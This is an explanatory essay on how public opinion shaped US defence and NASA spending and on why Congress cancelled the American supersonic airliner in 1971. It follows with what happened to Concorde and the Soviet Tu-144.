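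Bartels then examined three House votes from November and December 1981: on a 2% cut to weapons buying and research, on the defence bill itself, and on the final compromise with the Senate. He used each member's votes and circumstances to estimate the defence budget the member would have preferred, allowing for party, taxes, military spending in the member's state and how well Reagan had done in the district. Each extra point on the opinion scale was associated with a preferred budget almost $13 billion larger. The national average was 1.2 points in favour of more spending, so Bartels attributes about $16 billion in extra spending to public opinion. Congress raised the budget by about that much after inflation, to just under $200 billion.

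He acknowledges that the close match is partly luck. He had only about 19 respondents per district, and although he corrected for the resulting noise, his margin of error runs from roughly $2 billion to $30 billion. The timing is better than in most studies because he measured opinion a year before the votes.

Members in safe seats responded to public opinion about as much as members in close ones, the result that bears most on constraint. If officials follow opinion because they fear losing their seats, members with narrow majorities should have followed it more closely. Bartels suggests that some members may feel a duty to represent their constituents' strong opinions. Voters and members of Congress may also have been persuaded by the same events, since both were alarmed in late 1979 when Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. That would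 explain why Congress as a whole voted for more defence spending, but not so easily why members from more hawkish districts wanted more than others. Perhaps those members shared their districts' views.

Opinion in this case also pushed for the race, so it was not a constraint. It was unusually strong. In 1980 about a third of Americans named defence or foreign policy as the country's most important problem, whereas few had cared much about the Moon race in the 1960s. Bartels warns that shifts in opinion of this size and salience are rare.

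Much of the public's enthusiasm for more defence spending had gone by the time the House voted in late 1981, yet appropriations kept rising, by 40% in real terms over Reagan's first five years. Congress seems to have responded faster when the public wanted more spending than when that demand faded, probably because Reagan wanted the increases. One cycle cannot prove a rule, but public opinion probably has more effect when it agrees with the president than when it opposes him, which is the only time it could constrain him.

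*Public Opinion and the Common Defense* (Hartley and Russett, 1992) compared changes in public opinion with changes in US military spending over time, controlling for other influences. Changes in opinion consistently affected spending, and they mattered more than the federal deficit or whether the Soviet Union was behaving in a hostile or cooperative way. But Soviet military spending and the gap between the two countries' military budgets mattered more than opinion, as one would expect in a race.

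Hartley and Russett may have overestimated how much public opinion affected spending. They combined all the polls from each year into a single figure and found no sign that the public reacted to spending. Wlezien argues that the public does react, and that most of the reaction has happened by December, just after Congress has settled the next year's budget. A yearly average mixes polls from before and after that decision. In his view, this hides the public's reaction and exaggerates the government's response to the public.

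Polls have a mixed record of predicting defence spending, which is a harder test than explaining past spending. Higgs and Kilduff claimed in 1993 that polls alone could accurately predict changes in defence spending from the mid-1960s through the 1980s. Brauer (1994), in *Public opinion*, found that from 1986 their model often got even the direction of change wrong. Wlezien also notes that if officials followed opinion closely, the demand for change would soon settle. Instead, Americans' spending preferences drifted in a conservative direction through the 1970s and in a liberal one through the 1980s, which suggests that officials gave people only part of what they wanted.

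### NASA's budget

The General Social Survey has included a question about "the space exploration program" since the early 1970s, according to the National Research Council's *Pathways to Exploration* (2014). The question does not include a price or a rival country. Its wording has stayed the same, so the answers are easier to compare across decades than those from the polls on Apollo.

Alan Steinberg compared these answers with NASA's budget in a 2011 paper in *Space Policy*, summarised in The Space Review's *Having their Moon Pies and eating them, too*. He scored "too much" as −1, "about right" as 0 and "too little" as 1, and averaged the scores for each year from 1973 to 2008. Every average was below zero, so the public leaned towards cuts throughout. For this reason, he described a higher score as greater tolerance for spending, not as support for it.

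The answer depends on how one measures the budget. In dollars adjusted for inflation, the correlation with tolerance was 0.33, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. As a share of all federal spending, it was −0.73, so NASA's share tended to be smaller in years when people were more tolerant. Agencies prepare budgets long in advance, so Steinberg also compared each budget with opinion two years earlier, which gave correlations of 0.52 for dollars and −0.45 for share. He concludes that Congress satisfies two audiences, cutting NASA's share for the many who want less and raising its dollars when tolerance is higher.

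Congress probably does not adjust NASA's share of the federal budget deliberately to suit public opinion. The share falls whenever the rest of the government grows faster than NASA, and pensions and health care grew a great deal in those years for reasons unrelated to space. A smaller share would also please few voters, since most have little idea how large it is. The evidence that NASA's dollars follow earlier opinion is modest too. A correlation of 0.52 means that opinion could account for about a quarter of the variation in those dollars, and two series that both drift over 35 years will often correlate without any connection. Public tolerance of space spending rose from 1976 to 1980, but the budget did not start to grow until 1982. From 1992 to 1996 tolerance rose while the budget fell.

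*NASA Funding in Congress* (2020) cites Steinberg's view that public opinion has no clear link to members' votes for more space spending. It also cites an older finding that Congress usually sets budgets by making only slight changes to the previous year's figure. *NASA's Quest for Human Spaceflight Popular Appeal* (Cowing, 2018) reprints the abstract of an article in which Launius similarly finds that public support mattered less to NASA than most writers have assumed. In his account, a small group of supporters has pushed the agency forward, a small group of opponents has resisted it, and a larger number of people have accepted things as they were. If most people will accept whatever the current level of spending is, they give Congress no signal to change it.

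The Global Strategy Group's *The Next Fronter* (2026) found in a June poll that few American voters thought the country spent too much on space. Most Americans had thought so in 1973. Most voters in 2026 were content with current spending and hesitant to add money without a compelling reason, but by a wide margin they thought it important to stay at the cutting edge of space exploration, even if that meant spending more. NASA's share of the budget had shrunk over much of the half-century between the two dates, so public opinion may have responded to lower spending like a very slow thermostat. Another possible explanation is that the public has forgotten what Apollo cost.

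Politicians have talked about competition with China in any case. In July 2023, two leading members of the subcommittees that fund NASA defended money for a return to the Moon. The Space Review quotes Senator Jerry Moran on the need to "maintain our strategic advantage in space", and Representative Hal Rogers spoke of countering China.

### Who shapes the opinion?

Officials also help to shape public opinion, which the statistical studies mostly treat as an influence on them. In the 1980 campaign the Republicans accused President Carter of neglecting defence while Soviet power grew. Bartels writes that much of this was unfounded, since Carter's first three defence budgets had roughly kept up with inflation. The accusation still helped to turn general unease into demand for more spending, though slightly more Americans had wanted an increase than a cut even before the events in Iran and Afghanistan.

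Hartley and Russett tested whether the government systematically manipulates opinion on military spending and found no evidence that it does. This counts against regular manipulation by the government during the Cold War, but it is weaker evidence about any one campaign. Reagan was also not yet in the government when he made his case.

The difficulty also affects Wlezien's model, which uses dislike of the Soviet Union as a proxy for the amount of defence people want (P∗). Most Americans had no direct experience of the Soviet Union and learned about it from journalists and politicians. If a president's speeches make people more hostile to a rival, the president has raised P∗, and will then appear to be following public opinion when asking for a larger budget. In *Cold war belligerence and U.S. public opinion toward defense spending*, Witko tried to separate the influence of Soviet conduct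 from that of American leaders' belligerence by recording hostile acts and statements on both sides. He expected Americans to have reacted to both.

A close match between opinion and spending could mean that the public constrained officials or that officials persuaded the public. Constraint is easier to recognise when officials try to persuade people and fail. Something like that happened in 1981 and 1982, when public demand for more defence spending fell while Reagan was still asking for more.

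Researchers also disagree about whose opinion influences policy. Gilens concluded that American policy was virtually unrelated to what people on low and middle incomes wanted. If so, a national average would be a poor guide to the pressure on Congress. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this conclusion arose because researchers looked only at issues on which income groups disagreed. A pattern in part of the data can differ from the pattern in the whole, or even reverse it. Enns warns that other common ways of measuring responsiveness can be equally misleading, which is a reason for caution about all the figures here.

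### What annual totals leave out

An annual budget is a poor measure of how fast a programme is moving. A study of budget totals would count NASA's 1963 appropriation as an increase, although Kennedy and Webb expected it to delay the Moon landing. It would also miss changes of aim, such as Nixon's switch from Moon landings to the Space Shuttle.

The public and NASA can also agree on a total budget and disagree about how to spend it. In a 2018 poll that ranked NASA's activities, Americans put monitoring the climate and watching for dangerous asteroids at the top, and sending astronauts to the Moon and Mars at the bottom. Dreier (2018) noticed that this was nearly the reverse of how NASA spent its money. Earth science received about 9% of the $20.5 billion budget, and work on asteroids about 0.5%. Dreier concludes that public opinion does not strongly influence investment in space.

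Budget totals can hide what happens to a single project. SDI took only about 1% of the defence budget in the late 1980s, so Congress could have cancelled it without visibly changing the figures that Hartley and Russett analysed. The money for the SST came through the Department of Transportation, not the defence or NASA budgets. Almost all of this research also concerns the United States, as Wlezien and Soroka noted when they set out to repeat it elsewhere. Researchers cannot run the same test on a government that does not publish honest budgets or allow free polling.

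The studies support the view that public opinion influences overall spending. When Americans feared a rival more, they wanted a larger defence budget, and Congress granted part of the increase, usually after a delay. When the fear eased, so did the demand, though spending was slower to fall. The same influence could leave a particular missile or aircraft programme unaffected, or lead to its cancellation if its opponents were better organised than its supporters. Establishing which happened requires examining the votes, letters and lobbying around that programme.

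## Why did Congress cancel the American supersonic airliner?

Congress funded the supersonic airliner throughout the 1960s, but both houses voted against it between December 1970 and March 1971. President Nixon, Boeing and the main federation of American trade unions all wanted to continue, and the rival Concorde was already flying. Voters' opposition may have outweighed the argument for competing with Concorde, but the plane was also late, expensive and more than twice as heavy as the government had planned.

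### The fear of Concorde

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build Concorde together. Najeeb Halaby, who ran the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), had wanted an American supersonic airliner since he took office in 1961, and the agreement gave him his best argument. That month he warned Kennedy that the country would lose over 50,000 jobs if Concorde succeeded, and that a president might someday have to fly in a foreign aircraft. Kennedy associated the plane with the French president and told Halaby, "We'll beat that bastard de Gaulle". *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program* (Horwitch, 1982) traces Halaby's lobbying through government files.

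Juan Trippe, the president of Pan American, wanted a larger and faster American plane, but as insurance he ordered six Concordes and announced the order on 4 June 1963. This angered Kennedy, who was about to announce an American programme and did so the next day. He told Congress that the government would spend no more than $750 million and that manufacturers would pay a quarter of the cost. He also gave three grounds for stopping: insoluble technical problems, an unprofitable plane, or a sonic boom that disturbed the public too much. According to *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history of the scientists' part in the dispute, the consultants whose market estimates Kennedy used had already found "no economic justification" for the project.

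Senior officials soon stopped worrying about Concorde. In 1964 President Johnson gave control of the programme to a committee under Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, who said in May 1965 that the United States need not hurry. The FAA responded with reports that Concorde was on schedule, and in November the committee conceded that it might become a serious threat. By the following spring the CIA was reporting trouble with Concorde's engines. Horwitch concludes that fear of Concorde was never strong enough to speed up the American plane, but at several points it saved the programme from critics who might otherwise have ended it.

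The airlines' fear was more practical. Charles Tillinghast, the president of TWA, told McNamara's committee in December 1966 that he would love to skip Concorde because it cost so much per seat to run. But if the American plane came more than about eighteen months after Concorde, he said, TWA would have to buy Concordes to keep up with its competitors.

Boeing won the contract on the last day of 1966 with a plane whose wings would spread out for take-off and fold back for supersonic flight. The machinery that moved the wings was too heavy, and in 1968 the company switched to fixed wings. The FAA chose a bigger plane over a smaller one that would have made less money, and the design weight reached 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's target of 350,000.

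### Eight booms a day

An aircraft flying faster than sound outruns the pressure waves that would otherwise move the air ahead of it gently aside. The air piles up into a shock wave, which trails behind the plane in a cone, and people on the ground hear a bang as the cone passes over them. The boom is heard along the whole supersonic part of the flight, in a strip tens of miles wide. Heavier planes make stronger booms, and flying higher weakens them. Kennedy's proposal allowed booms to raise the air pressure by up to 2 pounds per square foot while the plane accelerated and 1.5 while it cruised, and compared a boom of 2.5 to thunder or an explosion at close range.

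In 1964 the FAA tested how well people would tolerate sonic booms. Military jets flew supersonic over Oklahoma City about eight times a day for five months, at regular hours in daylight. Bell (1974), in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, counts 1,254 flights, 15,452 complaints and 4,901 claims for damage. When the flights ended in July, a local newspaper ran the headline "SILENCE IS DEAFENING". In a poll at the end of the test, 73% of residents said they could learn to live with booms of that strength.

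The question asked only whether people could put up with the booms, and most people in Oklahoma City said they could. More than a quarter said they could not, even though the test was mild. The booms averaged 1.3 pounds, came at predictable times and never woke anyone at night, whereas Boeing's final design would have produced about 2 pounds in cruise and 3.5 while accelerating. A national network of routes would have put millions of people under the flight paths. If a quarter of them could not get used to the booms, the government would have faced a very large number of angry people, many of whom would have had broken windows.

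The FAA's managers remained hopeful. In January 1965 Gordon Bain, then the programme's director, told reporters at a missile range in New Mexico that many damage claims were spurious. As he spoke, a fighter broke the sound barrier 500 feet up and knocked out windows beside him. An unnamed official was blunter in 1966, telling the New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom". Bain's successor, General Jewell Maxwell, still believed in 1968 that people would come to accept the boom.

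The government gave way on the sonic boom before Congress cancelled the plane. In September 1969 Nixon's transport secretary promised that the SST would not fly supersonic over the United States, and in April 1970 the FAA proposed a formal ban. That counts as constraint by redirection, since officials had for years based their sales forecasts on flights over land. Chatham and Huddle (1971) observe in *The Supersonic Transport*, a Library of Congress study, that flying supersonic only over oceans would reduce the aircraft's economic advantage. In 1965 Pentagon economists had expected airlines to buy roughly 100 American SSTs by 1985 if the boom restricted its routes. Supporters later said that the government would need sales of 300 to recover its money. The two figures come from different years and may rest on different assumptions, but the gap is large. Some of the later case against the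 SST that looked purely economic therefore began with people's dislike of the noise.

### The campaign before 1970

In *The Great Boomdoggle*, Suisman divides the opposition into three phases and argues that the sonic boom was the key to its victory. Until 1966 the opposition depended largely on Bo Lundberg, the head of Sweden's aeronautical research institute, who had been writing and speaking against supersonic airliners since 1960. William Shurcliff, a physicist at Harvard, read one of Lundberg's articles. "I was so amazed I practically memorized the article," he told The Harvard Crimson. In March 1967 Shurcliff and the biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom.

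The League grew to about 4,000 members, and Shurcliff ran it on evenings and weekends. His press releases appeared in an average of five newspapers a day in 1967 and 1968, and many papers printed his maps of the "bang zones" under likely routes. His handbook on the SST sold more than 100,000 paperback copies, and he mailed thousands more to members of Congress and airline officials. The case history credits him, more than anyone else, with making supersonic flights over the United States impossible.

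Yet he had no visible effect on Congress in those years. William Proxmire of Wisconsin, the SST's most persistent critic in the Senate, won 31 votes for cutting its budget in 1966, before the League existed, but only 19 in 1967 and 22 in 1969. Warren Magnuson, who with Henry Jackson represented Boeing's home state of Washington, boasted after the 1967 vote that he could have taken half of Proxmire's 19 votes if he had needed them. Magnuson and Jackson both chaired important committees and could grant or refuse favours to other senators.

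### Nixon overrides his advisers

Soon after he took office in 1969, Nixon ordered two reviews of the SST. In the first, panels of officials from across the government examined the plane's finances and effects on people. One panel reported that the threat from Concorde was not materialising, and another that a very high percentage of people would find the sonic boom intolerable. James Beggs, the under secretary of transportation, wrote a summary so favourable to the plane that Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, complained in writing that it misrepresented the panels. Richard Garwin, a physicist, led the second review, in which outside experts advised Nixon to end the development contracts and withdraw government support.

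Nixon announced in September 1969 that he would go ahead with the supersonic airliner. He said the only question was whether the world would fly in American supersonic planes "or in the transports of other nations". DuBridge then changed his position, telling a congressman who opposed the plane, "I am a soldier." The following summer the White House asked Walter Hickel, the interior secretary, for his opinion. It returned his letter with the paragraphs doubting the plane's finances marked for deletion, and Hickel removed them.

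Expert dissent had little effect by itself. Representative Henry Reuss of Wisconsin forced the government to release the first review, and it appeared in the *Congressional Record* on 31 October 1969. Within seven weeks both houses approved more money for the SST by wide margins. Garwin's report stayed secret until August 1971, after Congress had cancelled the programme.

### How the votes changed

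The table gives the main votes as Bell reports them, apart from the Senate's in March 1971, which comes from Time.

| Date | Chamber and question | For the SST | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | House: delete almost all funds | 125 | 70 |
| August 1966 | Senate: cut $280 million to $80 million | 58 | 31 |
| October 1967 | Senate: cut $142 million to $1 million | 54 | 19 |
| November 1969 | House: delete all funds | 126 | 64 |
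| December 1969 | Senate: delete all funds | 58 | 22 |
| May 1970 | House: procedural vote that kept the funds | 176 | 162 |
| 3 December 1970 | Senate: delete all funds | 41 | 52 |
| 8 December 1970 | House: accept the Senate's cut | 213 | 174 |
| 18 March 1971 | House: delete all funds | 203 | 217 |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate: restore the funds | 46 | 51 |
| May 1971 | Senate: revive the programme | 37 | 58 |

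Some of these figures are uncertain. The case history gives the House vote of May 1970 as 176 to 172. Bell's total for March 1971 does not match his own count by party, which adds up to 215 votes against the plane, but the result is the same either way.

Boeing was nearly ready to build the plane in 1970, and the administration asked for $290 million, more than three times the previous year's budget. The request reached the House a month after the first Earth Day, a nationwide day of environmental teach-ins. Meanwhile, Laurence Moss, an engineer who had worked in the Department of Transportation, used a wealthy schoolteacher's donation to unite the scattered opponents in the Coalition Against the SST. Shurcliff's League supplied a substantial part of the Coalition's later funds.

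The Coalition was good at turning experts' objections into arguments politicians could use. It helped persuade fifteen of the sixteen prominent economists the organisers approached, from the free-market Milton Friedman to the liberal John Kenneth Galbraith, to publish statements opposing federal support for the plane. When the Department of Transportation sent members of Congress a map of the subcontracts their states could expect, the economist George Eads drew one showing that taxpayers in all but a few states would pay more than their states received.

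Garwin also testified in public that year. His best-known claim was that one SST at an airport would be as noisy as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. He compared the SST's 125 decibels with the 108-decibel limit for new subsonic jets. Sound energy increases tenfold with every 10 decibels, so a 17-decibel difference is a factor of 10^1.7, or about 50. But people hear a 10-decibel increase as roughly a doubling of loudness, so the SST would have sounded a little over three times as loud. Karl Kryter, who devised the noise scale, thought Garwin's comparison was correct but overdone. He added that even a three- or fourfold increase was unacceptable where people already found the noise hard to bear.

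Russell Train, who chaired Nixon's Council on Environmental Quality, warned in May 1970 that exhaust from 500 supersonic planes might thin the ozone layer and alter the climate. One atmospheric physicist later estimated that the planes would cause 10,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year. William Kellogg, a scientist who testified for the plane, replied that anyone who moved from Washington to Boulder, Colorado, which is a mile higher, would lose as much protection from the sun. Nobody could settle the dispute at the time, but supporters found the warnings hard to dismiss once a senior official had repeated them.

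Environmental groups made the plane an issue in the 1970 Senate campaigns. According to *The Supersonic Transport*, many senators who had voted for it came under attack and announced that they now opposed it. Some may have thought the promise was safe to make, because Proxmire's attempts to stop the plane had always failed. On 3 December, a month after the election, he won the Senate vote. The Senate had supported the plane by 58 to 22 a year earlier, and its membership was almost unchanged because the new senators had not yet taken their seats. The change therefore came from sitting senators, which looks like rational anticipation.

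An aide to Magnuson said the old methods had failed because trading votes works when an issue is small, but not when the whole country is watching. In Patterson's terms, the salience of the SST had risen. Senators could no longer vote for the plane unnoticed, whether or not national opinion had turned against it.

The House was slower to change, and on 8 December, after the elections, it still refused to accept the Senate's cut. Senate opponents then filibustered the negotiators' compromise, and supporters twice failed to get the votes to end the debate. Stopgap funding then kept the SST going until the end of March 1971.

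Supporters asked Congress in the spring to approve only two prototypes, which could do no lasting harm to the atmosphere. But the House voted under a new rule that let tellers record how each member voted on the plane itself. Previously, members had decided most amendments by walking past tellers who counted them without taking names, and the earlier roll calls on the SST had been about procedure. Support fell only from 213 to 203 between December and March, while opposition rose from 174 to 217. Judging by those totals, much of the change came from newly elected members and people who had missed the December vote, rather than from supporters who changed sides.

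Six days later, Nixon lost the votes of 17 Republican senators, more than a third of his party in the Senate. Time noted that seven of the 11 new senators voted against the plane, as had seven of the 11 people they replaced. Replacing senators had therefore made no difference, so if the elections changed the Senate's vote, they did so by frightening its members.

In May the House reversed itself when Edward Boland of Massachusetts persuaded it to continue the programme with the $85 million it had set aside to close it down. William Allen, Boeing's chairman, then said that restarting would cost another $500 million to $1 billion, and several wavering senators gave up on the plane. The Senate rejected the revival by 58 to 37. Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast* quotes a disappointed congressman who complained that Boeing and General Electric, which was building the engines, "seemed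 to welcome the cancellations". The House changed its mind within eight weeks, which also suggests that few of its members feared losing their seats over the SST.

### What the public thought

The case history attributes the cancellation to widespread public opposition, and Bell relies on votes, hearings, press reports and letters from members of Congress. Neither account uses a national poll, so they cannot show whether most Americans wanted the plane cancelled, or whether most had a view at all.

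The complaints in Oklahoma City were a sign of real anger, but their number was a poor guide to how many people shared it. Even if every complaint came from a different person, only about 5% of the city's 300,000 people complained. That is far below the 27% who did not think they could learn to live with the booms, so many people who objected probably never wrote or telephoned.

Letters to Congress have the same weakness, and campaigners can increase their number. Shurcliff valued members of his League who could not afford to donate but wrote often to their congressmen. A few thousand such people could fill a senator's postbag. Clinton Anderson's mail had run against the SST, but he could not tell how many of his constituents agreed with the writers. Still, as with gun control, the people who write may matter more to a senator than the people who would answer a pollster.

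A vote in Congress shows which side a member took but not why. Some supporters were following local opinion too. Representative Mike McCormack of Washington, whose district did not include Boeing, reluctantly backed the prototypes because his constituents wanted them.

### The members' own reasons

In 1974 Bell sent questionnaires to 395 current and former members of Congress, including every House member who had changed sides, to learn why they had voted as they did. He received 114 usable replies. Among those who had turned against the SST, more gave economic reasons than environmental ones. Senator Robert Packwood of Oregon preferred to spend the money on projects such as a fast train between Salem and Portland. Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, said that the Vietnam War was straining the country's resources. Others still thought the plane was a good idea and hoped that private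 companies would build one.

Several of the same people still believed that environmental opposition had decided the matter for Congress as a whole. Supporters of the plane often agreed, some bitterly. Bell concludes that the economic and environmental cases together defeated the plane, and that neither could have done so alone.

That is plausible, but Bell's survey is weaker evidence than it looks. Only about 19 of the replies came from members who had switched from support to opposition. They replied three years after the cancellation, when fuel was scarce and an aircraft that burned so much of it looked even worse than it had in 1971, and politicians have reason to remember their votes as careful judgements about money. Bell's original questionnaire asked whether campaign groups had contacted the member. The short version, which brought in many more replies, asked for the member's main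 reasons, an assessment of the environmental arguments and any other comments. Neither version asked about constituents' letters or the next election, so a senator who turned against the SST after a thousand letters about its cost would appear in the results as an economic opponent, even though voters had changed that senator's mind.

### Cost, design and recession

The programme had become more expensive. By 1971 the government had spent over $800 million, more than Kennedy's limit, and Garwin's panel thought production might need another $3 billion to $5 billion. Supporters argued that stopping would waste the money already spent. The economist Paul Samuelson told senators that the same argument would be even stronger after they had spent another billion. But the size of the annual request doesn't explain the defeat. In 1966 the Senate approved $280 million by 58 to 31, and the $290 million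 it refused in 1970 was worth less after inflation. Between the two votes, the expected total cost had risen and the Vietnam War had made money scarcer, but the plane had also become a public controversy.

Boeing's design failure probably mattered most because it delayed the program. Under the original contract, Boeing was supposed to build two prototypes by 1969. If it had, both would probably have been flying before Earth Day, and Congress would have been asked to stop a plane that already existed. The years lost on the swinging wing pushed the biggest spending request since 1966 into an election year when the environment had become a national issue.

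The recession gave Congress reasons both to keep the SST and to cancel it. According to *The Space Shuttle Decision*, the aerospace industry went from 235,000 scientists and engineers in 1968 to 145,000 in 1972. That gave Congress a reason to keep the SST as a jobs programme, and George Meany, the head of the AFL-CIO union federation, was the first witness to testify for it in the Senate in March 1971. The economist Wassily Leontief replied that the project would create fewer than 3,000 new jobs in the near future. But the recession also hurt the airlines, which already had new jets sitting idle and could not afford planes at about $40 million each. A recession usually makes it harder to cancel a project that employs people in many states, so this one was probably not the main cause of the cancellation.

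Experts had doubted the plane's economics since before Kennedy announced it, but their reviews in 1969 changed neither Nixon's mind nor the votes in Congress. The following year, organised opponents publicised those doubts and linked them to noise, the atmosphere and individual senators' re-election. Without this campaign, Congress would probably have paid for the prototypes in 1970. The campaign would have been much less likely to succeed against a plane that was on time and clearly profitable. Halaby, who had done more than almost anyone to start the programme, later said that an American SST would have been a financial disaster for the manufacturer, the government and the airlines.

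### Why the race argument failed

The Soviet Tu-144 first flew on the last day of 1968. Concorde followed in March 1969 and went supersonic that October. Foreign competition was therefore more real when Congress withdrew than at any time since 1963, and the plane's supporters emphasized it. Unions and manufacturers took out full-page advertisements that showed the Tu-144 and announced a supersonic service that was "the best that rubles could buy". The Aerospace Industries Association warned that Britain, France and Russia meant to break into a market in which American companies had built at least 83% of the aircraft then flying.

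Horwitch thinks that large government projects need a "shield" against protest. National defence had protected the atomic bomb project, and prestige had protected Apollo. He thinks the SST's shield failed because Americans' attitudes to technology and government programmes had changed by the late 1960s, and foreign competition could not reverse that. The 1969 fight over the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system had also shown Congress that it could challenge a president on advanced technology.

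Changing attitudes are hard to measure, and this argument was weak for simpler reasons. The SST was a commercial product, and Senator John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky decided to oppose it after learning that the military had no use for it. The government's forecast of defeat was also fairly mild. Its officials said that European success could cut the American share of the airliner market by 15 percentage points, and opponents pointed out that this would leave 69%. Losing would not carry the danger of losing a missile race, and it might even save money. Representative H. R. Gross of Iowa had suggested in 1968 that the United States let the British and French take the risk, and copy Concorde if it worked.

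Some contemporaries nevertheless thought that public opinion was the main difference between the competing countries. An editorial in the New Zealand newspaper The Press (30 March 1971) quoted the New York Times as saying that the Russians could go on with "this dangerous toy" because they could ignore their public. The editorial added that British and French leaders could not ignore theirs, though voters there were not yet as aroused as Americans had been.

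## What happened to the supersonic race after the United States withdrew?

The race continued after the United States withdrew. On 18 March 1971, the day the House of Representatives voted to stop the American supersonic airliner, the British cabinet discussed whether to stop Concorde. Ministers already knew that the plane had no chance of making a profit, but they carried on. The Soviet Union started flying mail on the Tu-144 in December 1975, and Concorde began carrying passengers the next month. The American withdrawal did make winning less valuable, because Concorde's makers needed American airlines, airports and passengers, and many Americans still objected to the noise.

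### A treaty with no way out

British ministers approved Concorde in November 1962 without much confidence. The cabinet committee that studied the proposal admitted it had reached no final conclusion. Henry Brooke, a Treasury minister, worried that neither the manufacturers nor BOAC, the state airline, would put in any money of their own. *Concorde* (Owen, 2002) describes how the commitment grew as officials drafted it. The July draft covered further feasibility studies, for which the Treasury limit was £50,000. By early November the draft covered designing an aircraft, and the agreement signed on 29 November covered both design and production.

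The British and French governments signed a formal treaty, registered it with the United Nations, and included no provision for either side to withdraw. In *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage*, Sakade says they chose a treaty to protect the project from American pressure to drop it. Tony Benn, who became Britain's minister of technology in 1966, gave a different reason in FlightGlobal. He said that Harold Macmillan, the prime minister when the treaty was signed, doubted the French would keep going and insisted on a "no-cancellation" clause. Benn was probably remembering the treaty's effect rather than its wording, but if he was right about the motive, Macmillan's precaution against a French withdrawal ended up keeping Britain in the project.

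Harold Wilson's Labour government tried to leave the Concorde programme within days of taking office in October 1964. It had inherited a large balance-of-payments deficit and wanted to cut "prestige projects". The French refused to stop, and *A treaty too far* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002) describes how ministers discovered that the agreement was an international treaty, not a commercial contract. The government gave in early in 1965.

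Later British cabinets considered cancelling Concorde several times. In 1969 the attorney general put the chance of having to pay France "unacceptable costs" at fifty-fifty, according to History of Government's *Concorde's first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019). Benn reminded his colleagues that 16,000 people were building the plane, half of them in Bristol, where he had his seat. The next year Edward Heath's Conservative government heard that the International Court might award France between £40 million and £230 million. Heath was also negotiating to join the European Economic Community, and France had twice vetoed British membership. In March 1971 he ruled out cancellation because he did not want to go before the court. In 1974 Labour again wanted to cancel, while France wanted to build 19 planes instead of 16, and they compromised by continuing with a limit on production.

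Historians disagree about whether staying was the cheaper choice. Sakade argues that Britain would have spent less by paying the penalty, and contrasts this with Johnman and Lynch's conclusion, drawn from the early 1960s, that cancelling would have cost more than continuing. They may disagree partly because of the figures available at each date. In 1962 ministers expected development to cost £150 million to £170 million, but the final bill was over £1.3 billion. British prices roughly tripled in that time, so inflation explains only part of the increase. According to *When Missions Fail* (2023), the economist David Henderson ranked Concorde among the three worst civil investment decisions in history in 1977.

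Money, not public pressure, was behind these attempts to leave. Richard Wiggs, a British schoolteacher, founded the Anti-Concorde Project in 1967 and took out newspaper advertisements against Concorde, but he had no equivalent of the annual votes that William Proxmire could force in the Senate. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons rarely loses a vote on its own spending, and both main parties had supported Concorde in office. Wiggs could win only by persuading ministers, and many of them already agreed with him that the plane would lose money.

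The British case weakens the argument that voters explain why the United States stopped first. Heath's cabinet shared most of Congress's economic doubts and was more certain of them, but a treaty, a court and a diplomatic negotiation stood in its way. Congress needed only to withhold the next year's money. Americans were probably angrier about the plane than the British, but they had a much easier way to act on their anger.

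### The plane that did not need voters

Soviet leaders ordered the Tu-144 in July 1963 and never had to defend it in an election. Newspapers could not campaign against it, residents under the flight path could not form a league or sue, and no legislature could refuse the money. The Soviets flew the plane supersonically over their own territory, between Moscow and Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan. The American government had promised its citizens that it would not do the same over the United States.

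The Soviet Tu-144 still failed, and sooner than Concorde. One crashed at the Paris Air Show in June 1973, killing its crew of six and eight people on the ground. The engines burned so much fuel in cruise that the plane could barely fly the Alma-Ata route with a useful load. The airline Aeroflot, which had shown little enthusiasm for the plane, began passenger flights in November 1977 and ended them in June 1978, days after a newer version crashed on a test flight. The Tu-144 had made 55 passenger flights and carried about 3,200 people. The Soviet Union built 16 of them.

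Because the Soviet government did not have to answer to public opinion, it could keep spending for years after an elected government might have stopped. But its airline flew the resulting airliner only about once a week for seven months. This is the best evidence that the technology was a bad investment, whatever the public thought of it.

### How American opposition reached Concorde

In 1973, the FAA finalized its ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States, with exceptions mainly for testing. It banned supersonic speeds instead of limiting the strength of sonic booms because researchers could not say how strong a boom people would accept. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) attributes the ban to "significant public backlash" from people who had lived under the agency's test flights. Officials seldom credit the public so plainly, but the FAA wrote this half a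 century later in a document proposing to lift the ban, so it had a reason to present the rule as a response to old aircraft.

Concorde could still fly at full speed across the Atlantic, but not across the American continent. That ruled out a fast service between New York and Los Angeles and made the plane less useful to American airlines than to foreign ones.

By the late 1960s, sixteen airlines held options on 74 Concordes. Pan American and TWA dropped theirs in January 1973, and nearly all the others followed. American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde Jet* gives the commercial reason. Concorde had about 100 seats and used more fuel than a Boeing 747, which could hold up to 452 people. History of Government puts more weight on the 1973 oil crisis and worries about the sonic boom. But the oil crisis began in October, nine months after the two most important customers had left. The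 FAA had not yet finalized its ban on overland flight in January either, but it had proposed the ban in 1970, so airlines could plan on it.

The American withdrawal may also have made it easier for the airlines to leave. Tillinghast had admitted that TWA would buy the plane only to keep up with its competitors. Once either TWA or Pan American dropped out, the other had no American competitor to keep up with. Each had wanted the plane largely because the other might have it, and governments talk about technology races in the same way.

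The dispute over landing rights began when Concorde was ready to fly passengers. In February 1976 William Coleman, President Ford's transportation secretary, approved a 16-month trial of Concorde flights to Washington and New York. The federal government owned Dulles airport outside Washington, and flights there started in May. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which ran Kennedy airport, refused to let the plane land. Opponents there objected to the noise at take-off, not to sonic booms, since Concorde would slow down before it reached the coast. Residents near the airport formed a coalition against the plane and drove slowly round the terminals in long processions to block traffic.

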